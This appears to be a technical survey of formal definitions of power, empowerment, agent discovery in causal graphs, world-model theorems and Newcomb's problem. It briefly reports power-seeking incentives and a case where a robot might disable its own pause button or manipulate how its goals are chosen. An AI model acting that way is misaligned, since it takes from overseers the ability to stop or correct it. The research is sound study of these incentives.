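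Tarsney asks whether an agent would choose more power if we knew nothing about its goals. He draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats every outcome alike, gives no range of utility functions zero probability, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options. Tarsney proves results for four definitions of power. Two of them let us relabel the outcomes before comparing, so that the power to choose between A and B can equal the power to choose between C and D.

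| Definition | Requirement for more power | Probability that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other situation's lotteries, and more | Above one half |
| Interiority | All the other situation's lotteries, with room to move in every direction | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion after relabelling | At least one half |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority after relabelling | Above one half |

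The proof for inclusion uses the geometric fact that if the larger set contains a lottery the smaller set lacks, some utility function, along with all sufficiently similar ones, ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. The random agent has one of these utility functions with positive probability. With any other utility function, the larger set is still at least as good, so the agent prefers it or chooses at random. The proof for interiority starts with the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The resulting lottery is slightly better and is always in the larger set.

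An agent may also accept a risk to gain power. Suppose the gardener can have a reliable valve and a tarpaulin installed, but a botched job would leave the grass in the state he likes least. He already has a 0.95 chance of wet grass, so if he wants that, he should accept any risk of a botched job below 5%. If he wants dry grass, he should accept any risk below 50%.

The definitions can disagree when two situations serve different goals. Suppose the gardener can own either a sprinkler or a tarpaulin. The sprinkler gives a range of 0.50 to 0.95 for the probability of wet grass, and the tarpaulin gives 0 to 0.50. Neither range includes the other. Swapping the labels "wet" and "dry" changes the sprinkler's range to 0.05 to 0.50, which lies within the tarpaulin's, so the tarpaulin gives more power by permuted inclusion. But a gardener who wants wet grass will choose the sprinkler, and one who wants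 dry grass will choose the tarpaulin. If both goals are equally likely, so are both choices. Tarsney gives a three-outcome example with the same result, which is why his theorem for permuted inclusion guarantees only "at least one half".

All four definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can work. Take a raffle with four prizes. In one version, the player can exclude a prize, which leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, the player can raise one prize to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. A player who likes every prize but one does better in the first version, where excluding that prize guarantees a good one, than in the second, where the chance of a good one is at most 5/6. A player who likes only one prize does better in the second version, where the chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without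 knowing which type of player is more common, we can't say which version most players would choose.

Tarsney considers a natural measure of power, which averages the greatest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes. The average is 31/48 for both versions of the raffle, but if nearly all players were of one type, almost every player would choose the same version.

Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's objection that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. For example, if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, having more of it can't make an agent worse off. Tarsney admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary and that real choices rarely satisfy such demanding conditions, since most actions rule out some possibilities. He argues that the results still explain why an agent would make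 sacrifices to gain power, and that they also cover more specific goals such as survival and information.

### Averaging over possible goals

A complete ranking becomes possible once we specify a distribution over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, do this for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

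where the average is over reward functions R. V*(s) is the greatest expected sum of rewards the agent can collect from s onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. We subtract R(s) because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

For a single decision with a lasting outcome, this reduces to the agent's best expected reward, averaged over goals. Suppose the gardener wants either wet grass or dry grass, and the two goals have equal weight.

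| Equipment | Best chance of wet grass | Best chance of dry grass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sprinkler | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Tarpaulin | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 |

An agent with no choice always scores 0.5 here, because the probabilities of wet and dry grass add up to 1. The sprinkler changes the probability of wet grass by 0.45, and the gardener's score exceeds 0.5 by half of that, or 0.225. For two equally weighted, opposite goals, average power is therefore another way of expressing the difference in probabilities.

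The result changes if goals are less extreme. Suppose the gardener's utilities for wet and dry grass are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The sprinkler then raises his average best result only from 0.5 to 0.575, because he often cares little whether the grass is wet or dry.

### A measure for people who make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want an AI system to increase human power without guessing what people actually want. For each possible goal g, which is a set of states the person might wish to reach, they estimate the probability V(g) that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power in bits is

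W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals.

A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Reliability counts for more when the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. For example, suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes. The sum is 2 for the first person. The second can give each of four outcomes a probability of one half, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is 2 when ζ = 1 but only 1 when ζ = 2. With ζ = 2, the first person therefore has 1 bit of power and the second has 0.

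With ζ = 2, the gardener's power is log₂(0.95² + 0.50²), or 0.20 bits. Without the sprinkler it would be −1 bit. A negative value means that outcomes are uncertain and the person can do little about it. The gardener's empowerment over the grass is 0.21 bits, which is close to his power only by coincidence.

V(g) depends on what people know and how well they choose. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot has labelled the buttons and committed to the labels, a careful person has nearly 1 bit of power. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess. They then achieve either goal with probability one half, and their power is −1 bit, less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot just did task A.

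Having too many options can also reduce power. Suppose someone is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. They choose correctly 92% of the time with two options, 55% with ten, and 28% with thirty. For ζ = 2, the sum is about 1.7, 3.0 and 2.3 respectively, and it peaks at ten options. Empowerment would keep rising with the number of options because it assumes the agent uses them perfectly.

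Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. Their analysis also found undesirable incentives. For example, a robot that rated itself as very useful to people might disable its own pause button.

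### How goal-based power relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single decision, W is at least as large as empowerment if every outcome is a goal, the person chooses perfectly, and ζ = 1. Under these conditions, the gardener's W is log₂(0.95 + 0.50), or 0.54 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.21 bits.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a result in the other direction. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows. For equally likely goals that can't be attained together, they show that

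a floor calculated from W ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

The lower bound comes from considering an observer who sees what happened and guesses that the person wanted it. If people usually attain their goals, the observer is usually right, so events must carry information about the goals. Goals affect events only through actions, so this information can't exceed the capacity of those actions.

Suppose the gardener is equally likely to want wet or dry grass and sets the sprinkler accordingly. A neighbour who sees only the grass can guess his goal correctly with probability 0.725, which implies that the goal revelation is at least 0.15 bits. Its actual value is 0.205 bits, just below the empowerment of 0.208 bits.

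High power therefore implies that empowerment can't be too low, but high empowerment doesn't imply power. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. A robot can either give them a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or help them reach any goal they choose. The board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment but makes every goal unattainable. Helping them makes all four goals attainable but gives only 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board.

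Goal revelation doesn't guarantee power either. Suppose an interface gives users what they want 90% of the time, and someone swaps its two controls without telling them. The users now never get what they want, but an observer who knows about the swap can infer their goals just as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

These examples were constructed to make the measures differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each, and made every outcome a goal. The measures were correlated, but the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments.

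### Votes and other people's policies

An agent's power often depends on what other agents do. Suppose three people vote on a proposal that needs two votes to pass, and the other two each decide by tossing a fair coin. If you vote yes, the proposal passes unless both of them vote no, so it passes with probability 3/4. If you vote no, it passes only if both vote yes, which has probability 1/4. Your vote therefore changes the probability that the proposal passes by 1/2.

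This is also the probability that the other two disagree, which is when your vote decides the result. The Banzhaf index is the share of the other voters' possible combinations of votes in which one voter is decisive, and here it is 1/2. Unlike the degree of responsibility, it measures power before the vote.

The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of the other votes as equally likely. We can use the do-operator to calculate the effect of a vote under any policies the other voters might follow.

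| How the other two vote | Passes if you vote yes | Passes if you vote no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Each votes yes with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Both follow the same coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies you, one tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One opposes you, one tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The voting rule is the same in every row. In the last two rows, another person's vote is downstream of yours, so part of your power comes from how that person responds. The assumption about how the others vote matters even more in larger groups. With eleven voters, one vote changes the probability by about 0.25 if the other ten toss coins, but by only about 0.0015 if each of them votes yes with probability 0.9.

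### Working out what the others will do

A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. It lets us derive other agents' policies from their goals instead of assuming the policies. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

For example, the gardener's neighbour waters whenever she sees the sprinkler off. Suppose wet grass has a utility of 1 for her, using her hose has a utility of −0.3, and neither she nor the gardener looks at the sky. With the sprinkler off, her hose raises the probability of wet grass from 0.50 to 0.95, so she uses it. With the sprinkler on, it adds only 0.045, so she doesn't. The gardener therefore has no influence on whether the grass is wet, and his average power is 0.5, the same as if he had no choice. If using the hose had a utility of −0.5,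 she would never use it and his average power would return to 0.725, so his power depends on her preferences even when his own equipment stays the same.

In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) study what groups of agents can do, leaving out utilities. They translate a structural causal model into a concurrent game, in which the agents' moves, sometimes made at the same time, determine the next state. An agent's move is an intervention on the variable it controls. Agents whose variables come earlier in the causal order move first.

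In one example, a car approaches an obstacle while the driver is distracted. A detector reports the obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. The car collides only if neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. The driver and the detector move first, leading to one of four states. The assistant then moves, leading to one of eight.

Either the driver or the assistant can prevent a collision alone, but they can guarantee a collision only by acting together. The detector can do neither by itself. But if the driver stays distracted and the assistant brakes only when it gets a report, the detector could cause a collision by failing to report the obstacle. Kerkhove and colleagues relate such strategies to actual causation under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If a group's actions caused an outcome, the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided the other agents acted according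 to the causal model. The proviso is needed because the detector's report could be a cause of the safe outcome even though the detector could not guarantee a different outcome regardless of what the others did.

### Empowerment among several agents

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to agents that affect one another. The method treats each agent's actions as a signal sent to its own future state, and the other agents' actions as noise. The amount of noise depends on how the others vary their actions, so the method updates each agent's action distribution in turn until no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing its distribution. For continuous movement, the method uses a linear approximation to make this calculation manageable.

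The three voters are a simple analogue. If they all vote by tossing fair coins, none can transmit more information through the result by voting differently, and each has 0.19 bits of empowerment. If they acted as one agent, they would have 1 bit, which is more than the sum of their individual amounts.

Shah and colleagues report that two mechanically linked agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but one came to dominate when their strengths differed. In a simulated flock, agents that each maximised their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Treating other agents as noise works less well when they respond to what an agent does. For example, a voter with a loyal follower has far more power than we would calculate by treating the other votes as coin tosses.

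One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. When people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'.

For an AI system that affects many people, Heitzig and Potham must also decide whether it may reduce one person's power to increase another's. With their preferred settings, each person adds a penalty of 1/2^W, where W is their power in bits, and the system tries to keep the total low. If someone loses their last choice between two certain outcomes, their penalty rises from 1/2 to 1. Someone else with at least 1 bit of power has a penalty of at most 1/2, so no increase in that person's power could offset the rise.

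### Dividing outcomes and weighting goals

The main objection to all these measures is that their results depend on how the modeller divides up outcomes and weights goals. The gardener's numbers show that this problem is serious.

Suppose we divide wet grass into "wet with rain" and "wet without rain", without changing the garden or the gardener's options. His best chances are then 0.50 for wet with rain, 0.45 for wet without rain, and 0.50 for dry. His average power falls from 0.725 to 0.48, partly because an agent with no choice among three outcomes scores only 1/3. On Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2, his power falls from 0.20 bits to −0.51.

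The weights given to different goals can change which option ranks higher. With equal weights, the tarpaulin gives slightly more average power than the sprinkler, 0.75 compared with 0.725. If nine goals out of ten are for wet grass, the sprinkler gives 0.905 and the tarpaulin only 0.55. Even what the gardener can guarantee depends on how the worlds are described. He doesn't control whether the grass is wet or dry, but if the worlds in his frame also record whether the sprinkler was switched on, he controls that.

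Heitzig and Potham answer part of the objection by using broad events as goals. They reject single states because the resulting measure would behave badly under a more detailed description of the world. They also suggest that language models could supply general goals, without data on what a particular person wants. This makes the choice of goals more systematic, but someone still has to decide which events to include.

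Measures that don't use goals have the same problem, as the board of useless switches shows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that their numbers depend on the set of goals chosen, and warn that a robot told to maximise goal-based power could manipulate that choice. They don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective.

Tarsney has a better reply to part of the problem. His results for inclusion and interiority don't depend on how common each goal is, and their proofs don't assume that all outcomes are treated alike. Inclusion also mostly holds when the outcomes are described differently. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, it still does after we merge some of the outcomes, although the two may then offer the same lotteries. However, these results leave most pairs of situations unranked.

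He adds that incompleteness matters less for an agent that might gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would favour having such power, unless its alternatives were already very good or gaining power required very large sacrifices. He expects these results to predict much less in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

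For the gardener, this means that having a tarpaulin as well as a sprinkler can't reduce his power, however outcomes are divided or goals are weighted, since he could always leave the tarpaulin rolled up. This assumes that nobody else reacts to his having it. If the neighbour saw the tarpaulin and locked up the gardener's sprinkler, the gardener could end up with less power.

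## Finding the agent when the diagram does not mark it

The modeller has labelled the decision variable in every diagram so far that contains one. The probabilities alone can't justify that label. For example, the gardener's original table for the sprinkler describes a habit, but the same table could describe a timer with an unreliable light sensor.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

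The rock example shows why the definition refers to changed circumstances. An earlier formal definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if one can describe its behaviour more briefly by attributing an objective to it. Kenton and colleagues object that this earlier definition depends only on what the system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident may count as an agent. The earlier definition also fails for a system that makes a single two-way choice, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as possible.

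### Mechanism variables

A mechanism variable stands for the rule that generates another variable. The one for rain contains the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the one for the sprinkler contains the gardener's policy. A mechanised graph gives every ordinary variable its own mechanism variable, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable. It also has an arrow from one mechanism to another wherever changing the first rule would change the second.

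The causal reading of a Bayesian network assumes there are no arrows of this second kind. This assumption holds for a gardener who keeps watering as often out of habit when the valve deteriorates, but it fails for one who gains 1 from wet grass and loses 0.3 by watering. On a clear day, watering is worthwhile for him only if the valve works more than 37.5% of the time. If it works less often, he stops watering, so the graph needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's.

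His policy also depends on the mechanism for rain, which he can't influence. If it rained on more than two thirds of clear days, he would not water on clear days. But his policy does not depend on how often the sky is cloudy, because he sees the sky before he chooses.

An agent can adapt only to changes it knows about. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish an intervention on a mechanism, which the agent can take into account when it forms its policy, from an intervention on an ordinary variable, which happens after the policy is formed. If the same situation recurs many times, intervening on a mechanism means changing the rule in every round and waiting for the agent to learn, while intervening on an ordinary variable means changing it in a single round after the learning is over.

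### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The arrows are D → X → U.

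| Position matches choice | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that knows these numbers goes right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. Changing either the ice or the cheese can therefore change its policy.

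An experimenter who didn't know which variable was the decision could find out as follows:

1. Take two variables, which may be mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed. Vary the first and watch the second. Draw an arrow if the second one's probabilities change. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Stop W from affecting its children, in a way the suspected agent can learn about, and check whether V's mechanism still responds to W's.
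3. Restore W's effects, stop V from affecting its children, and check whether the response disappears.
4. If the answer is yes in both steps 2 and 3, call the arrow terminal. Label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Step 1 finds arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D. Step 2 separates what the mouse wants from what only helps the mouse get it. If the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer adapts to the ice, so the arrow from X's mechanism is not terminal. U has no children, so the arrow from its mechanism remains after this step. In step 3, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, so the arrow from U's mechanism is terminal. D is therefore a decision, U is its utility,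 and X is a chance variable.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents choose optimally after every change to the mechanisms, and they break ties consistently. The experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and separate agents do not share a utility. Finally, only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them. This last assumption comes close to defining an agent as whatever passes the test. The theorem is best read as showing that a description of a system in terms of goals agrees with one in terms of experiments.

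The paper also gives cases where the procedure fails. If a robot and a human have the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. If an agent's choice directly affects only someone else's utility, the procedure can misclassify the choice as a chance variable.

### Errors that the mechanised graph exposes

The recommender that earns utility from predicted clicks may have an instrumental control incentive on its users' changed opinions after all. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the designers train the click predictor on ordinary data from past users, a change in how posts alter opinions will change the predictions, and therefore which posts the system chooses. The mechanised graph then has a path from the mechanism for changed opinions, through the mechanism for utility, to the system's policy, so the system is adapting to its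 effect on opinions.

The ordinary diagram looks the same whichever way the designers train the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision's has incoming arrows.

Another example is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose an action. An easy mistake is to mark only the critic as an agent, which wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. The experiments would reveal that the actor and the critic are both agents, with different utilities. A coarser diagram with fewer variables correctly shows a single agent with both incentives.

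### Objections and the authors' replies

Which variables count as decisions and utilities depends on which ones the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. In the forum discussion of a post about the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*, a co-author said he expected the presence of some agent to stay the same under a coarser choice of variables, but not the number of agents or the decision and utility labels, though he had no results to support this.

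A commenter there objected that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately from the variable it governs. The same commenter doubted that mechanisms are clearly distinct from ordinary variables, since people who reflect can change their policy in response to a single event. Another commenter argued that one must already know which part of a physical system is the policy before applying the test to it.

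The author replied that the division arises naturally when a situation repeats. Suppose the gardener's policy today depends on whether he watered yesterday and how wet the grass was. If we leave yesterday's events out of the diagram, yesterday's mechanism for the grass has an arrow directly to today's policy. We then get a mechanised graph by merging each of yesterday's mechanisms with today's. This is a good answer for systems that learn between rounds, but it doesn't help with someone who changes their mind halfway through a round.

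Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. The gardener's fixed habit is a similar case if he formed it years ago because watering worked.

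One commenter thought most readers would find this odd, since people think of agents as physical objects. Another asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again, but his ideas were only half developed.

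Asked how many experiments the procedure would need, he estimated that the number would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the procedure as written also tests each pair under every setting of all the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially. He added that the work's main value is conceptual, because an experiment that someone could run in principle makes the idea of an agent precise. When a reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions real systems and empirical data, he conceded that he had put the claim about conceptual value too strongly. The test does seem more useful for checking an existing diagram than for looking for agents in the world.

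### What an agent that adapts must know

An agent in this sense adapts when the world changes. If it adapts well to enough changes, it must have learned how the world works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for an agent that makes one decision, is told how its environment has changed, and has to choose well without further training.

The changes they consider are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, such as setting the sky to "clear" or swapping "clear" and "cloudy". They also allow random mixtures of these, such as setting the sky to "clear" with probability 0.3 and to "cloudy" otherwise.

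For almost all environments that meet two further conditions, the agent's optimal policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and probability tables for everything upstream of its utility. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its policies determine an approximate model. This model may lack weak arrows, and the errors in its tables grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies under such changes.

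The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a gardener has to decide whether to hang his washing outside without seeing the sky. Washing that dries outside is worth 1 to him, washing that gets rained on is worth −1, and washing left indoors is worth 0. He should hang it out if the probability of rain is below 0.5. We tell him that someone will prevent rain with probability m and otherwise make the sky cloudy. He switches from keeping the washing in to hanging it out when m passes 0.375. At that point, the overall probability of rain, which is (1 − m) times the probability of rain under a cloudy sky, must equal 0.5. The probability of rain under a cloudy sky is therefore 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

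His choices also reveal the direction of the arrow, which no record of the weather could do. If rain caused cloud, making the sky cloudy would leave the probability of rain at 0.5, and he would switch as soon as m rose above 0.

"Almost all" excludes environments with finely tuned probabilities. For example, a variable might change only how widely an outcome varies and not its average, and so never affect the agent's best choice. One of the two further conditions is that some change in the environment alters the best policy. The other, which is more restrictive, is that the agent's decision must not affect its utility through anything else in the environment. Hanging out washing meets this condition because it doesn't affect the rain, but turning on the sprinkler doesn't because its benefit comes through the grass.

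Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to agents that respond to the world without influencing it. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents that do influence the world, since they rule out that influence mainly to simplify the proofs.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does cover an agent's own influence. The agent pursues many goals in an environment with finitely many states, and it can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ does not change over time. Because the agent sees the whole state and chooses the action, these transition probabilities describe what its actions bring about, one step at a time.

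A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

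The table gives this bound for a transition with probability 0.9, such as the gardener's valve working.

| Greatest depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it meets the bound for long enough goals.

The procedure for extracting the estimate needs only the agent's choices. To find out how reliable the gardener's valve is, we give him a goal that he can achieve in either of two ways:

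1. He leaves the sprinkler off today, and over the next ten dry days on which he waters, the valve works at most r times.
2. He turns the sprinkler on today, and over the next ten such days, the valve works more than r times.

The agent's action today shows which result he thinks is more likely. We repeat the question for each value of r. If he chooses optimally, he picks the second option up to r = 8, where it has a probability of 0.74, and the first from r = 9, where it has a probability of 0.65. He switches at the median number of successes, 9, so we estimate the valve's reliability as 9/10. More trials make the estimate more precise. If the agent makes mistakes, the switch point is only roughly the median.

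The method is much like inferring someone's beliefs from the bets they accept. The gardener can affect which option succeeds only through today's choice.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimally pursues only goals about the next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For example, a gardener who only ever wants the grass wet or dry tonight needs to know that the sprinkler makes wet grass more likely, but not by how much.

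The extraction procedure was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For an agent that may randomise, δ has to be below one half, since otherwise it could toss a coin between the two options every time and reveal nothing. With goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

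√[2P(1 − P)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

The same bound holds if the agent sees only an unreliable signal of the state, or even if all states look identical. This is surprising because it seems to imply that an agent can know a world it can't see. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. Nothing penalises delay, so the agent can move at random and will eventually reach the required state often enough. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, between the two options. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden world. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for delay could also make the result false.

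A further result needs only much simpler goals, but it applies only to agents that do not randomise. The original procedure uses options that cover many sequences of successes and failures, whereas Cifuentes compares two sequences at a time. For example, we ask the gardener to choose between the valve sticking the next time he waters on a dry day and its working k times in a row. If the reliability is 0.9, a single failure has a probability of 0.1, a run of 21 successes has a probability of 0.109, and a run of 22 has a probability of 0.098. An optimal gardener therefore switches to the single failure at k = 22, which shows that the reliability is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

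### Why transitions can leave the causal graph open

An agent that knows every transition probability knows what its available actions will do, but it may not know how the variables within a state affect one another. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities give only the joint distribution of the next X and Y, which is almost never enough to tell whether X affects Y or Y affects X.

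Suppose the gardener's state records each day's sky and rain. He knows the probability of each combination for tomorrow, such as 0.4 for clouds with rain and 0.1 for clouds without rain. These probabilities are all he needs to plan for any sequence of goals with his present equipment. But if somebody else offers to disperse the clouds, he can't tell whether the probability of rain will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.5.

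If he could disperse clouds himself, the transition probabilities would already include the effect of doing so. He doesn't know the effects of interventions that he cannot perform. Adapting to changes in the environment requires that knowledge, so Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

### What the theorems leave open about actual systems

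All these results hold only if the system is competent enough. A system that does well on many tasks may still fall far short of the performance a theorem requires across all its goals or changes. The proof of the 2025 theorem needs only a small subset of the goals, but these are bets about how often something will happen over many trials, unlike most tasks people give to a system. The theorem also assumes a finite world whose transition probabilities never change.

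Even when a system meets the conditions, the theorems establish only that its policy contains the information in a model. Richens and colleagues state that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would also meet the conditions. The procedure can also miss knowledge, because an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Methods that examine a network's internals might find a model that the agent's choices don't reveal.

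Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract models from capable systems and use those models to check whether plans are safe. They leave developing algorithms that work at a realistic scale to future research. Rare events would be a particular problem. Suppose turning on the sprinkler bursts a pipe one time in a thousand. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.005, five times the true probability. A gardener could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the pipe can burst.

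## When the agent's choice is predicted or copied

To calculate what an agent can influence, we cut its decision off from its causes and then vary the decision. In the garden example, the cause is the sky. It is less clear that we should make this cut when the cause is the agent's own way of deciding and somebody else has already responded to it.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

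The graph has the same diamond shape as the garden graph. The agent's disposition, meaning whatever makes her take one box or two, is at the top. One arrow leads from the disposition to the act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. The act and the contents of the box determine how much money she gets. In the table, p is the probability that the opaque box is full, and the act always matches the disposition unless somebody intervenes.

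| Calculation | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervene on the disposition | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Intervening on the act deletes the arrow from the disposition, so p is the same for both options, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If we condition on the act or intervene on the disposition, the prediction varies with the choice. Taking both boxes then has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. In the second and third rows, taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

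*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) argues that the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify which of two games the agent is playing. In one, the agent freely sets the probability of each choice, and the predictor sets how the prediction depends on the choice. In the other, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and the agent then chooses independently of it. The two games have different Bayesian networks, and combining them can lead to a contradiction. Specifying the game determines the best choice, so the dispute is about which game the agent should think she is playing.

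### The case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theorists intervene on the act. The predictor has finished her work, so the opaque box is already full or already empty, and taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents a formula by Brian Skyrms that makes this reasoning explicit:

expected utility of an act = Σ P(K) · Σ P(C | K, act) · U(C, K, act),

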